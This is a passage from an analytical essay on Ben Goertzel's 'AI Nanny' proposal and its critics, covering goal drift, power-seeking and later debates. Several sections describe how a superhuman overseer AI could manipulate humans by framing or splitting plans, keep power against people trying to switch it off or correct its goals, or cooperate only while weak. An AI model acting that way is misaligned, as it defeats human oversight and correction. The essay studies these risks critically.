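The proposal also makes it hard to prepare for the handover. Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts from the essay on the web forum LessWrong, where the commenter jimrandomh pointed out that a more intelligent AI is itself a threatening technology. Somebody would have to research it and build prototypes while the Nanny was suppressing such work. Carl Shulman suggested that Goertzel probably meant to ban only unauthorized or unsupervised research. That would remove the contradiction, but the Nanny would then decide whether to authorize the project meant to replace it.

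### Five premises

Goertzel summarized his case in five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. Building an AI Nanny is significantly easier than building a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
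5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

He described premise 5 as a value judgement and the other four as empirical claims that were likely but not certain. He concluded that trying to build a Nanny was probably a good idea.

The first three premises support the view that people are in growing danger and cannot manage it unaided. But they would equally support any stronger form of control, including control by humans. The preference for a Nanny over Friendly AI depends on premise 4. Goertzel thought recent trends strongly supported the first three premises, but said only that premise 4 seemed commonsensical given current science and engineering.

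Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A Nanny could be easier to build than a good Singularity and still be far too hard. Goertzel also needs to show that a Nanny is less likely to go wrong than the alternatives, and that someone could finish it before somebody else built a more dangerous AI. None of the premises addresses either point.

Premise 5 is the reason for the time limit, but 200 years is already a very long constraint for someone who expects technology to advance exponentially. Goertzel also suggested that people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved by then. Richard Kennaway, replying to Althaus, cited Britain's income tax as a temporary measure that never ended. Sir Robert Peel introduced the present tax as a temporary measure in 1842, and it still expires every year but has always been renewed.

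### From Steward to Nanny

The Nanny is recognizably the Singularity Steward of 2004, but several of its features had changed.

| | Singularity Steward (2004) | AI Nanny (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No fixed end | Hands over control within 200 years |
| Intelligence | Somewhat above human | As far above humans as humans are above apes |
| Powers | Mass surveillance, perhaps including brain scans; alteration of brains in extreme cases | Mass surveillance; control of robots and links to factories, cars and homes |
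| Consent | In the cautious version, no move towards a Transcension unless the vast majority agrees | No action that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it; no vote on the handover |
| Goertzel's view | Perhaps the best option if nobody could predict in time what a self-improving AI would do | Perhaps the best path for humanity, though the idea "irritates" him |

The most important change is that the Nanny may act unless it predicts that people would object, whereas the cautious Steward had to wait for them to agree to a Transcension. The Nanny's rule is more practical for a machine that makes millions of decisions a day, but it leaves the Nanny to judge what people would think.

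Goertzel's support for the idea had grown but was still limited. He wrote that he wanted a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, with more people thinking about how to engineer a Nanny and looking for alternatives.

### Objections that Goertzel answered

Goertzel had discussed the AI Nanny with people for about a year, and he answered their objections in the essay. Some thought it would be too hard to build. He replied that researchers could probably do it in a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project, and he cited a survey at a 2009 AGI conference in which a sizeable share of the experts expected human-level AGI within a few decades.

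Goertzel thought that turning an AGI into a Nanny would not be very difficult if the AGI had explicit goals, as in OpenCog, the kind of design he was working on. It might be harder with an AGI that closely copied the brain, because its designers would understand its workings less well. Today's most capable AI systems are closer to this second case, because they are large neural networks that developers train rather than program with explicit goals.

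Other critics asked how anyone could specify the Nanny's goals precisely enough. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relied on instructing the Nanny to keep an open mind, but conceded that it might misinterpret that instruction too and closed-mindedly pursue the wrong goals. He therefore thought people should get to know such a system before giving it much power. This is sensible, but Yudkowsky's example of the selfish AI that cooperates while it is weak applies here too.

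On LessWrong, jimrandomh argued that the Nanny's open-mindedness was also dangerous, because it is very hard to make an AI accept corrections that improve its understanding of its goals without also making it accept ones that damage that understanding. Taking advice only from a few exceptionally good thinkers might help, but they would have to stay sane and keep their values for as long as the Nanny ruled.

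Goertzel was more confident that the Nanny would not turn into a dictator. He argued that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument to him in 2002. Goertzel could now accept it and still fear goal drift, because the Nanny, unlike a Friendly AI, would not radically rewrite itself.

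An AI can seek power without any change in its goals. Steve Omohundro had argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel considered the paper an instant classic but thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary and so applied to an AI competing with rivals of similar strength. The AI Nanny would have no such rivals unless someone secretly built one or aliens arrived.

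This reply is weak because power is useful for achieving almost any goal, whether or not an AI has competitors. A Nanny that already controlled so much might have little need to acquire more power, but it would have good reason to keep what it had. People who wanted to switch it off or correct its goals would threaten its ability to carry out those goals. Goertzel's design even instructs it to prevent technologies that pose such a threat.

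Goertzel's answers to the political objections were uneven. He granted that a Nanny would need something like a world government. Either one party would install it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He expected cooperation to become much easier once world leaders saw how dangerous technology was becoming. But they would have to see this decades before the danger was acute to leave time to build the Nanny.

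Critics worried that the builders might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replied that this would be risky, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. But people with secret control of a worldwide surveillance system and an army of robots would be hard to capture. Goertzel's other suggestion, that an open, international and democratic community should develop the Nanny, is better, but it works only if governments cooperate, and it would not help if one party installed the Nanny by itself.

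Another objection was that someone might discover a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to fix it. Goertzel replied only "Oops." His best answer is the one he gave about vague goals, that the Nanny has to be better than the alternatives, not perfectly safe. But an irreversible mistake is a much stronger reason for delay than a correctable one, and the first of the Nanny's built-in goals is to keep its goals unchanged.

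### How superhuman is "mildly superhuman"?

Goertzel called the Nanny "mildly superhuman", yet he suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. "Mildly" makes some sense compared with what he was trying to delay, since Chalmers defined the AI at the end of his argument as being as far beyond the most intelligent humans as humans are beyond a mouse. But the Nanny's superiority would not be mild for people trying to supervise it, who could no more check whether it was telling the truth than apes can check whether their keepers are.

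When critics asked how the Nanny would notice somebody building an AI more intelligent than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This answer depends on the Nanny being much more intelligent than humans, and the wider that gap, the weaker his safeguards become. The Nanny is supposed to listen to human suggestions and avoid what most humans would oppose, but it could probably get humans to go along with plans they don't understand, as a person usually can with chimpanzees.

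In the LessWrong discussion, jimrandomh described how this could happen. Whether people object to an action depends heavily on how someone presents it. The Nanny could take actions too complicated for people to understand, or split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. People might also come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

The gap could also grow, since the inhibition Goertzel proposed covers only rapid changes in the Nanny's intelligence. A Nanny that improved by a hypothetical 1% a year on some measure would score about 7.3 times as high after 200 years (1.01^200).

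### Drift without rewriting

Goertzel avoided the most severe form of his 2002 argument about goal drift by forbidding the Nanny to modify itself radically. The part of the argument about meaning still applies, because learning, like self-modification, changes the relations that give a concept its meaning. As jimrandomh put it, an AI that never rewrites itself can still drift as the world changes and as the definitions it uses to make sense of the world change.

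Goertzel, for example, hoped to make many copies of himself, some remaining roughly human and others gradually merging with vastly more powerful AI minds. Under the Nanny's goals, somebody would have to decide whether each copy counts towards a "strong majority of humans", and whether deleting one is an involuntary human death. Those decisions could change who had a say and whom the Nanny protected, even if the wording of the goals stayed the same for 200 years.

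Such drift would probably be slower than drift through self-modification, because the Nanny would not also be modifying the system it used to judge its goals. Some drift might be desirable, since a fixed 2011 definition of a human could exclude beings who deserve protection. But people would need to tell good changes in meaning from bad ones, and Goertzel offered them only the Nanny's open-mindedness as help.

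### Is a Nanny really easier than Friendly AI?

Several critics attacked premise 4. Replying to Althaus, Vladimir Nesov wrote that a Nanny seemed even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because its makers would face the usual difficulties to a similar degree and would also have to get it to carry out a specific wish. He feared that the proposal was vague enough for AGI projects to adopt its language without changing what they did. Another commenter, MinibearRex, argued that anyone able to program the right goals into a superhuman AI must already have solved the problem of stating human values.

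Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, were sceptical for a similar reason. Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* cites their 2012 chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" to support the claim that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the same control problems. If so, making it safe would require most of what a Friendly AI requires.

Goertzel had already heard the claim that a Nanny would be harder to build, and he called it "wholly implausible". He argued that keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically redesigned itself raised very difficult philosophical and technical problems, and that nobody could remove the uncertainty of creating something massively more intelligent than its makers. He considered a Nanny "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project.

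This answers only half of the objection. As with the Steward, limiting self-modification makes the Nanny's goals easier to preserve but doesn't make them good. The Nanny's makers have less to specify than the makers of a Friendly AI, since they need only describe a tolerable holding period, not an ideal future. But they still have to specify it well enough to trust a machine with control of the world, so premise 4 may be true without the Nanny being much safer.

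For this reason jimrandomh, who thought the Nanny better than any of Goertzel's earlier proposals, would have kept only the temporary cap on an AI's intelligence. The cap was probably a good safeguard during development and testing, jimrandomh argued, but giving a capped AI full control of the world had most of the difficulties and dangers of a complete Friendly AI.

### Who would finish first?

Chalmers found the idea worth serious consideration but raised a worry that Goertzel had not addressed. He argued that even if a Nanny is feasible, it must be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time anyone has built a Nanny at one level, an ordinary AI at the next level will probably exist and the Nanny will be obsolete.

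With this objection, Chalmers was disputing the unstated assumption that the Nanny would be ready in time. The objection is compatible with all five premises, including Premise 4, which compares the Nanny with a technology that would reliably produce a good Singularity. Chalmers compared it with an ordinary AI that comes with no such assurance.

Whether the Nanny would arrive in time depends on how long it takes to build and how long other developers need to reach the next level of intelligence. If turning an AI into a working Nanny takes three years and other developers need two, the Nanny arrives a year late. If they need ten, it arrives in plenty of time. Goertzel's argument is therefore stronger if takeoff is soft, and Chalmers's is stronger if it is hard. In 2003 Goertzel had expected something in between.

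Goertzel could shorten the first interval by starting from an AGI with explicit goals. He also expected surveillance technology to advance quickly for reasons unrelated to a Nanny. But the political agreement would take time too. His main answer would have to be the Manhattan Project. Chalmers considered a worldwide version of it, with far more resources than any rival, but doubted that so much coordination was feasible. He added that a single breakaway project could lead to something worse than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny. He didn't explain why, but people who left a worldwide project could take its best research with them.

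### A Nanny without general intelligence

Turchin agreed with Goertzel that only a powerful AI could monitor the whole world, but thought Goertzel's version would be too intelligent to control easily. He proposed using narrow AI instead, meaning systems that outperform people at particular tasks but lack general intelligence. He pointed to the code-breaking machines of the Second World War, which gave the Allies a large advantage in information even though they could only break codes. A modern equivalent could search huge amounts of data for signs of illegal AI research, while humans gave the orders.

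Turchin therefore rejected the assumption that a Nanny has to be an AGI. His proposal also weakens premise 3, since humans with good enough tools might be able to monitor technology. It avoids much of the problem of specifying a superhuman mind's goals, and it could be ready before AGI, which would help answer Chalmers's objection.

The plan's drawbacks are political. Turchin thought the most likely builder was the secret service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China. It would gain a decisive advantage through narrow AI, use that advantage to take over the world, set up a global "AI Police", and either ban advanced AI research or allow it to proceed slowly. He called the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and said he was describing the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, not recommending it. A country that overestimated its advantage could start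 a world war, and one that succeeded might become a corrupt, totalitarian world government. He much preferred that countries set up a committee on global risks through the United Nations, though he thought even that would need AI Police.

Goertzel had mentioned that one party might install a Nanny without permission, but he only called this "conceivable" and did not discuss it further. Turchin's account shows how violent this could be. It also worsens the problem of control by the builders, because his version gives them control by design, whereas Goertzel had at least hoped that an AI with its own goals would serve everyone. Turchin presented the scheme as temporary but set no date for it to end.

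Goertzel's comparison with a person supervising chimpanzees suggests another difficulty. Narrow AI might find laboratories and large computers, but it would lack the general understanding needed to recognize an unfamiliar danger. Turchin conceded that a world government without more advanced AI might fail to foresee future risks, and that building such AI would raise the control problem again.

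## Goertzel's other arguments of 2010–2012 and his views since

While developing the AI Nanny idea, Goertzel also argued that people should build AGI soon and in public. His own project, OpenCog, was an open-source AGI system that grew out of the Novamente code. The Singularity Institute helped fund its start in 2008, and for a time Goertzel held the title of the Institute's Director of Research. By autumn 2010, readers of his blog who shared the Institute's outlook were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that going ahead with AGI without complete certainty that it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust.

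### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel replied on 29 October. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) described the view he was attacking: anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but saw no reason to think it probable. Since he had never seen a clear argument for the idea, he assembled one from things that people around the Institute often said:

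1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon diverge from them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

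Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest. He thought human values were robust, because they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how such a takeoff would turn out for people.

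His defence of human values is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. In 2002 he guessed that an AGI was extremely likely to lose its Friendliness as it rewrote itself. Human values have changed even though human brains, bodies and needs have stayed much the same, and a self-modifying AGI might keep nothing so constant.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising, and it needs a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody has. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its goals through repeated self-modification, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

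His main complaint was that the Institute's supporters made a strong claim and retreated to a weaker one when challenged. He later recalled a class at Rutgers University in 2010 in which Anna Salamon said that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he pressed her, she cited the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she then said that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. The complaint is fair, but the risk could be well below "almost sure" and still be serious. A 10% chance of extinction, for example, would refute the Scary Idea but still be a very good reason to stop.

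Goertzel wanted to rely on experience instead of a proof. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then choose whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny". The Nanny was one of three options at this point, and ten months later he called it perhaps the best path. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff, and the first three premises of the Nanny proposal describe the same danger.

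### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, took up the dispute in an exchange that ran from January to May 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) both expected AGI within the century, thought it could be a catastrophe or the best thing that ever happened, and doubted that people would voluntarily halt technology. Goertzel asked the Institute to argue rigorously for the Scary Idea, repudiate it or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction.

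Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed more deeply about goals. Goertzel had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, without specifying the goals. By that definition, a machine could be vastly intelligent even if its only goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel still used the definition in his engineering, but he thought it missed something, because this goal seemed stupid to him and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals, and that the machine would have no reason to give it up.

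Goertzel then tried to define a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted freely with the world and could revise its highest goals in the light of experience. He added that working out every action from an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would also rely on other processes, which could move it away from its original goals. He had made this drift argument in 2002 as a warning, but here he used it to explain why people would be safe from the Mickey Mouse machine.

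In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle a mind could have almost any ultimate goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Goertzel did not much care what was possible in principle, and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that in the actual world, a system's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. For instance, he doubted that a superintelligence would keep wanting only to calculate the digits of pi, since the task needs so little intelligence. A commenter pointed out that people with no such built-in goal have happily spent their lives on pi, inventing algorithms and building supercomputers for it.

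Goertzel needs to show that intelligence pushes goals in a direction that is good for people, and the Interdependency Thesis doesn't show this even if it is true. A mind that has outgrown Mickey Mouse might find humans just as dull, as he himself predicted in 2001.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also returned to whether an AI would seek power and resources as a means to other ends. Goertzel still doubted it, unless something like natural selection had shaped the AI. Muehlhauser answered that any system that makes plans will take whatever steps further its goals. Goertzel replied that "optimizing" might describe a superhuman mind about as poorly as a dog's idea of eating and mating describes a person. He may be right, but if people cannot understand such a mind at all, they have no grounds for confidence that it is safe.

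Goertzel and Muehlhauser discussed the Nanny briefly. Goertzel complained that Muehlhauser and Salamon had dismissed it without explaining why it would need to keep its goals through radical self-modification, when he had designed it to avoid such modification. Muehlhauser replied that he expected advanced AIs to want to improve themselves so they could better achieve their goals, though he thought the Nanny idea deserved several papers.

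Goertzel closed by writing that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that getting someone else's work banned takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is about right as a description of democratic politics, but it doesn't follow that the burden of proof should be on those who want a ban when a project could kill people who never agreed to it. The standard is also a problem for the AI Nanny, which is meant to stop other people's work all over the world, because Goertzel had called the premises for building it likely, not ironclad.

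### Nine ways to improve the odds

In February 2012, a month after the academic article on the Nanny, Goertzel and Joel Pitt, a colleague on OpenCog, published a quite different plan in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). They rejected both the hope of guaranteeing Friendliness and the idea of throttling AGI research to protect humanity. They wanted instead to make a good outcome significantly more likely than not.

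They thought a ban would fail whether governments tried it before or after some dramatic success, an "AGI Sputnik". Before it, officials could not tell dangerous research from the useful narrow AI in search engines and call centres, and a dozen AGI experts at a recent workshop had failed to agree on tests of progress. After it, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would race ahead while others negotiated. They added that AGI research is easy to hide from other countries, unlike nuclear tests, and that a ban obeyed only by the more responsible countries could leave AGI development to the less responsible ones.

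Several of the nine measures concern how developers build and teach an AGI. It should learn ethics in the ways people do, from remembered cases, habit and empathy as well as explicit reasoning. Its teachers should suit their lessons to its stage of development. In OpenCog's case, human players would teach game characters, which would also watch how the players treated one another. The early stages of self-improvement should be slow and closely involve people. Goertzel and Pitt noted that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", the proposal to confine an AI and limit its contact with the outside world.

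They also recommended a stable hierarchy of goals, with human-Friendliness guiding the choice of those at the top. In 2002, Goertzel had said that putting "Be good to humans" at the top virtually guaranteed an upheaval. He had also expected a goal's meaning to slip away through the web of related concepts around it, whereas they now expected that web to help the goal survive. Both effects are possible, but the paper gives no evidence that the second is stronger.

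Goertzel and Pitt wanted to draw the content of the goals from the Internet and from long discussions between people who disagree. They hoped to produce a "Coherent Blended Volition", a set of values in which each party recognizes enough of the essence of its own view. They modeled this on a method of exploring future scenarios together that had helped to end apartheid peacefully. The proposal is friendlier to public opinion than Goertzel was in 2004, when he wanted to keep most people's belief in God out of any AGI. Religious believers would probably not accept a blend that excluded this belief.

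The remaining measures concern AGI as a field. A community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong, though the authors admitted that this would fail if one of them took off much faster than the others. Ethical theory should advance along with the software. Finally, developers should start soon, because the same ideas lead to slower progress on today's computers and tools than on later ones. Starting soon gives people longer to react at each stage, but it also brings the first dangerous system closer. The paper does not compare the two effects.

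### Open code and a Nanny

Goertzel and Pitt discussed an AGI Nanny as one way to make ethics and software advance together. They saw no reason in principle why it couldn't work, but asked how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. They also wrote that it was unclear whether a Nanny would be easier to create than an unpredictable, self-improving AGI. The Nanny proposal had compared the difficulty of building a Nanny only with that of building an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. The comparison with an unpredictable AGI matters for who finishes first, and Goertzel was no more confident about it than Chalmers had reason to be.

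The same page describes how the race could go. Two teams might start from one open code base, with one building a Nanny and the other hurrying towards a Singularity. The second team would have the easier job, since it could use the Nanny team's published work and leave out the restraints.

Open development is compatible with a Nanny only until the Nanny starts operating. Publishing the code would let outsiders check it for errors and for secret loyalties to the builders, one of the worries Goertzel had answered least well in 2011. Afterwards, the Nanny would have to stop people from running modified copies of a program that anyone could already have downloaded. It would also have to tell ordinary AI from the beginnings of AGI, the same problem that made a ban look hopeless, although a superhuman AI might manage this better than a government. Because the Nanny would have no equals to correct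 it, the measure that relies on a community of AGIs would not apply.

Goertzel and Pitt defended openness partly by arguing that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public. The Nanny proposal rests on the fear that they will soon make more use of it. Both claims could be true at different times, but then the case for open code weakens as AGI gets closer.

### The 2015 review and after

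Goertzel returned to these arguments when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the Institute's concerns famous. His review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), lists six tenets that he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He tended to accept that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that its course will be hard for people to predict, and that an AGI free to modify itself will probably abandon its original goals. He partly accepted that its new goals would have little in common with human values, but mostly rejected the last tenet, that this would quite likely mean the end of humanity.

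So the whole disagreement is about what happens after the goals have changed. Goertzel suggested that an AGI indifferent to people might go somewhere beyond their reach and leave them alone. He also argued again that AGIs would not be random minds, since they would grow from systems that people had built and taught. But if AGIs would probably abandon the goals people gave them, it is unclear how much of the teaching would last, especially as his genetic algorithms of 2001 had ended up in the same places almost regardless of where they began.

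He now disliked the picture of a mind as maximizing a fixed goal. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind keeps remaking its goals as it interacts with its surroundings, much as a growing child becomes interested in new things. An AGI that kept its first goals forever would never develop in this sense. He thought explicit goals might serve as scaffolding that a superintelligence would leave behind.

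In the same review, however, Goertzel defended the Nanny. He wrote that stopping all dangerous technology would take a global police state, which would be ethically questionable and "probably wouldn't work anyway". He granted that a Nanny would also be "a kind of 'police state'", but one with compassionate ethics and no material scarcity. He called his argument for it "certainly not bulletproof", though he thought it had fewer holes than Bostrom's case. He also suggested that something like a Nanny might emerge partly on its own, as people used AI to watch one another and those in power across the Internet.

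The Nanny needs stable goals, which a superintelligence will not have, according to the review. Goertzel could answer that the Nanny is only mildly superhuman and is not allowed to rewrite itself. But he had also described it as being as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and he gave no reason why a mind would outgrow its goals only beyond that level.

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Goertzel opposed the pause. In May, he told the news agency AFP that such systems could not become human-level general intelligences because they couldn't do complex multi-step reasoning or invent things far outside their training data. Language models have since done original research in mathematics, so this is no longer a good reason to oppose a pause.

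According to *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an account of a podcast interview from about the same time, Goertzel vehemently rejected Yudkowsky's expectation of extinction. He thought a superintelligence would most probably be indifferent to people, as he had guessed in 2001. He wanted open-source movements like the one behind Linux to control it democratically, and objected that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, trusted big companies or individual governments with it. He also thought that rigidly goal-oriented AI would probably lead to the disasters Yudkowsky feared, and that building AI to serve one company or country would make its goals unhealthily inflexible. Inflexible goals had been the main safeguard in his 2011 proposal for an AI Nanny. In October 2025 he restated much of this, and again favoured decentralized development, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*,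 his reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### Two predictions

In his 2011 essay on the Nanny, Goertzel expected advanced AGI to arise first from systems with explicit goals and designs based on cognitive science. He named OpenCog, MicroPsi and LIDA. So far he has been wrong about the route, since the most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks and include none of those three projects, though he could still say that true AGI has yet to arrive. He has partly adapted, and by 2023 he was combining neural networks with logic and simulated evolution in one shared store of knowledge.

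His warning that a poorly understood, brain-like AGI might be harder to turn into a Nanny has held up better. Developers of today's networks can write down the goals they want and train a model to follow them, but they cannot find the part of the network that holds a goal and check that it matches what they intended. They would also have to train in the first item of the Nanny's design, a strong inhibition against changing its goals, and could not check that directly either.

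In 2002 Goertzel worried that an infant AGI would have no concept of life or happiness for its teachers to work with. Language models have turned out better in this respect than he expected, because they pick up such concepts from human writing. They could also discuss human happiness well before they could do much to improve AI, an order Goertzel had predicted and Yudkowsky had doubted. But a system can understand what makes people happy without caring about it.

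Goertzel's claim that abstract values outlast concrete ones is harder to check. The nearest experiments test whether AI agents drift from an assigned task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but every model drifted to some degree. The agents' underlying networks did not change during the task, whereas Goertzel was talking about minds that rewrite themselves.

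No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared abstract and concrete values in the way his claim requires. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a principle such as promoting joy, growth and choice, and another on a rule such as never harming a person. They would then put both through the same long series of modifications, ideally chosen by the models. Scoring would be the hard part, because a broken rule is easy to spot, but a model could keep endorsing "growth" after it had come to mean something else by the word. The abstract value would then seem to have lasted when it had not.
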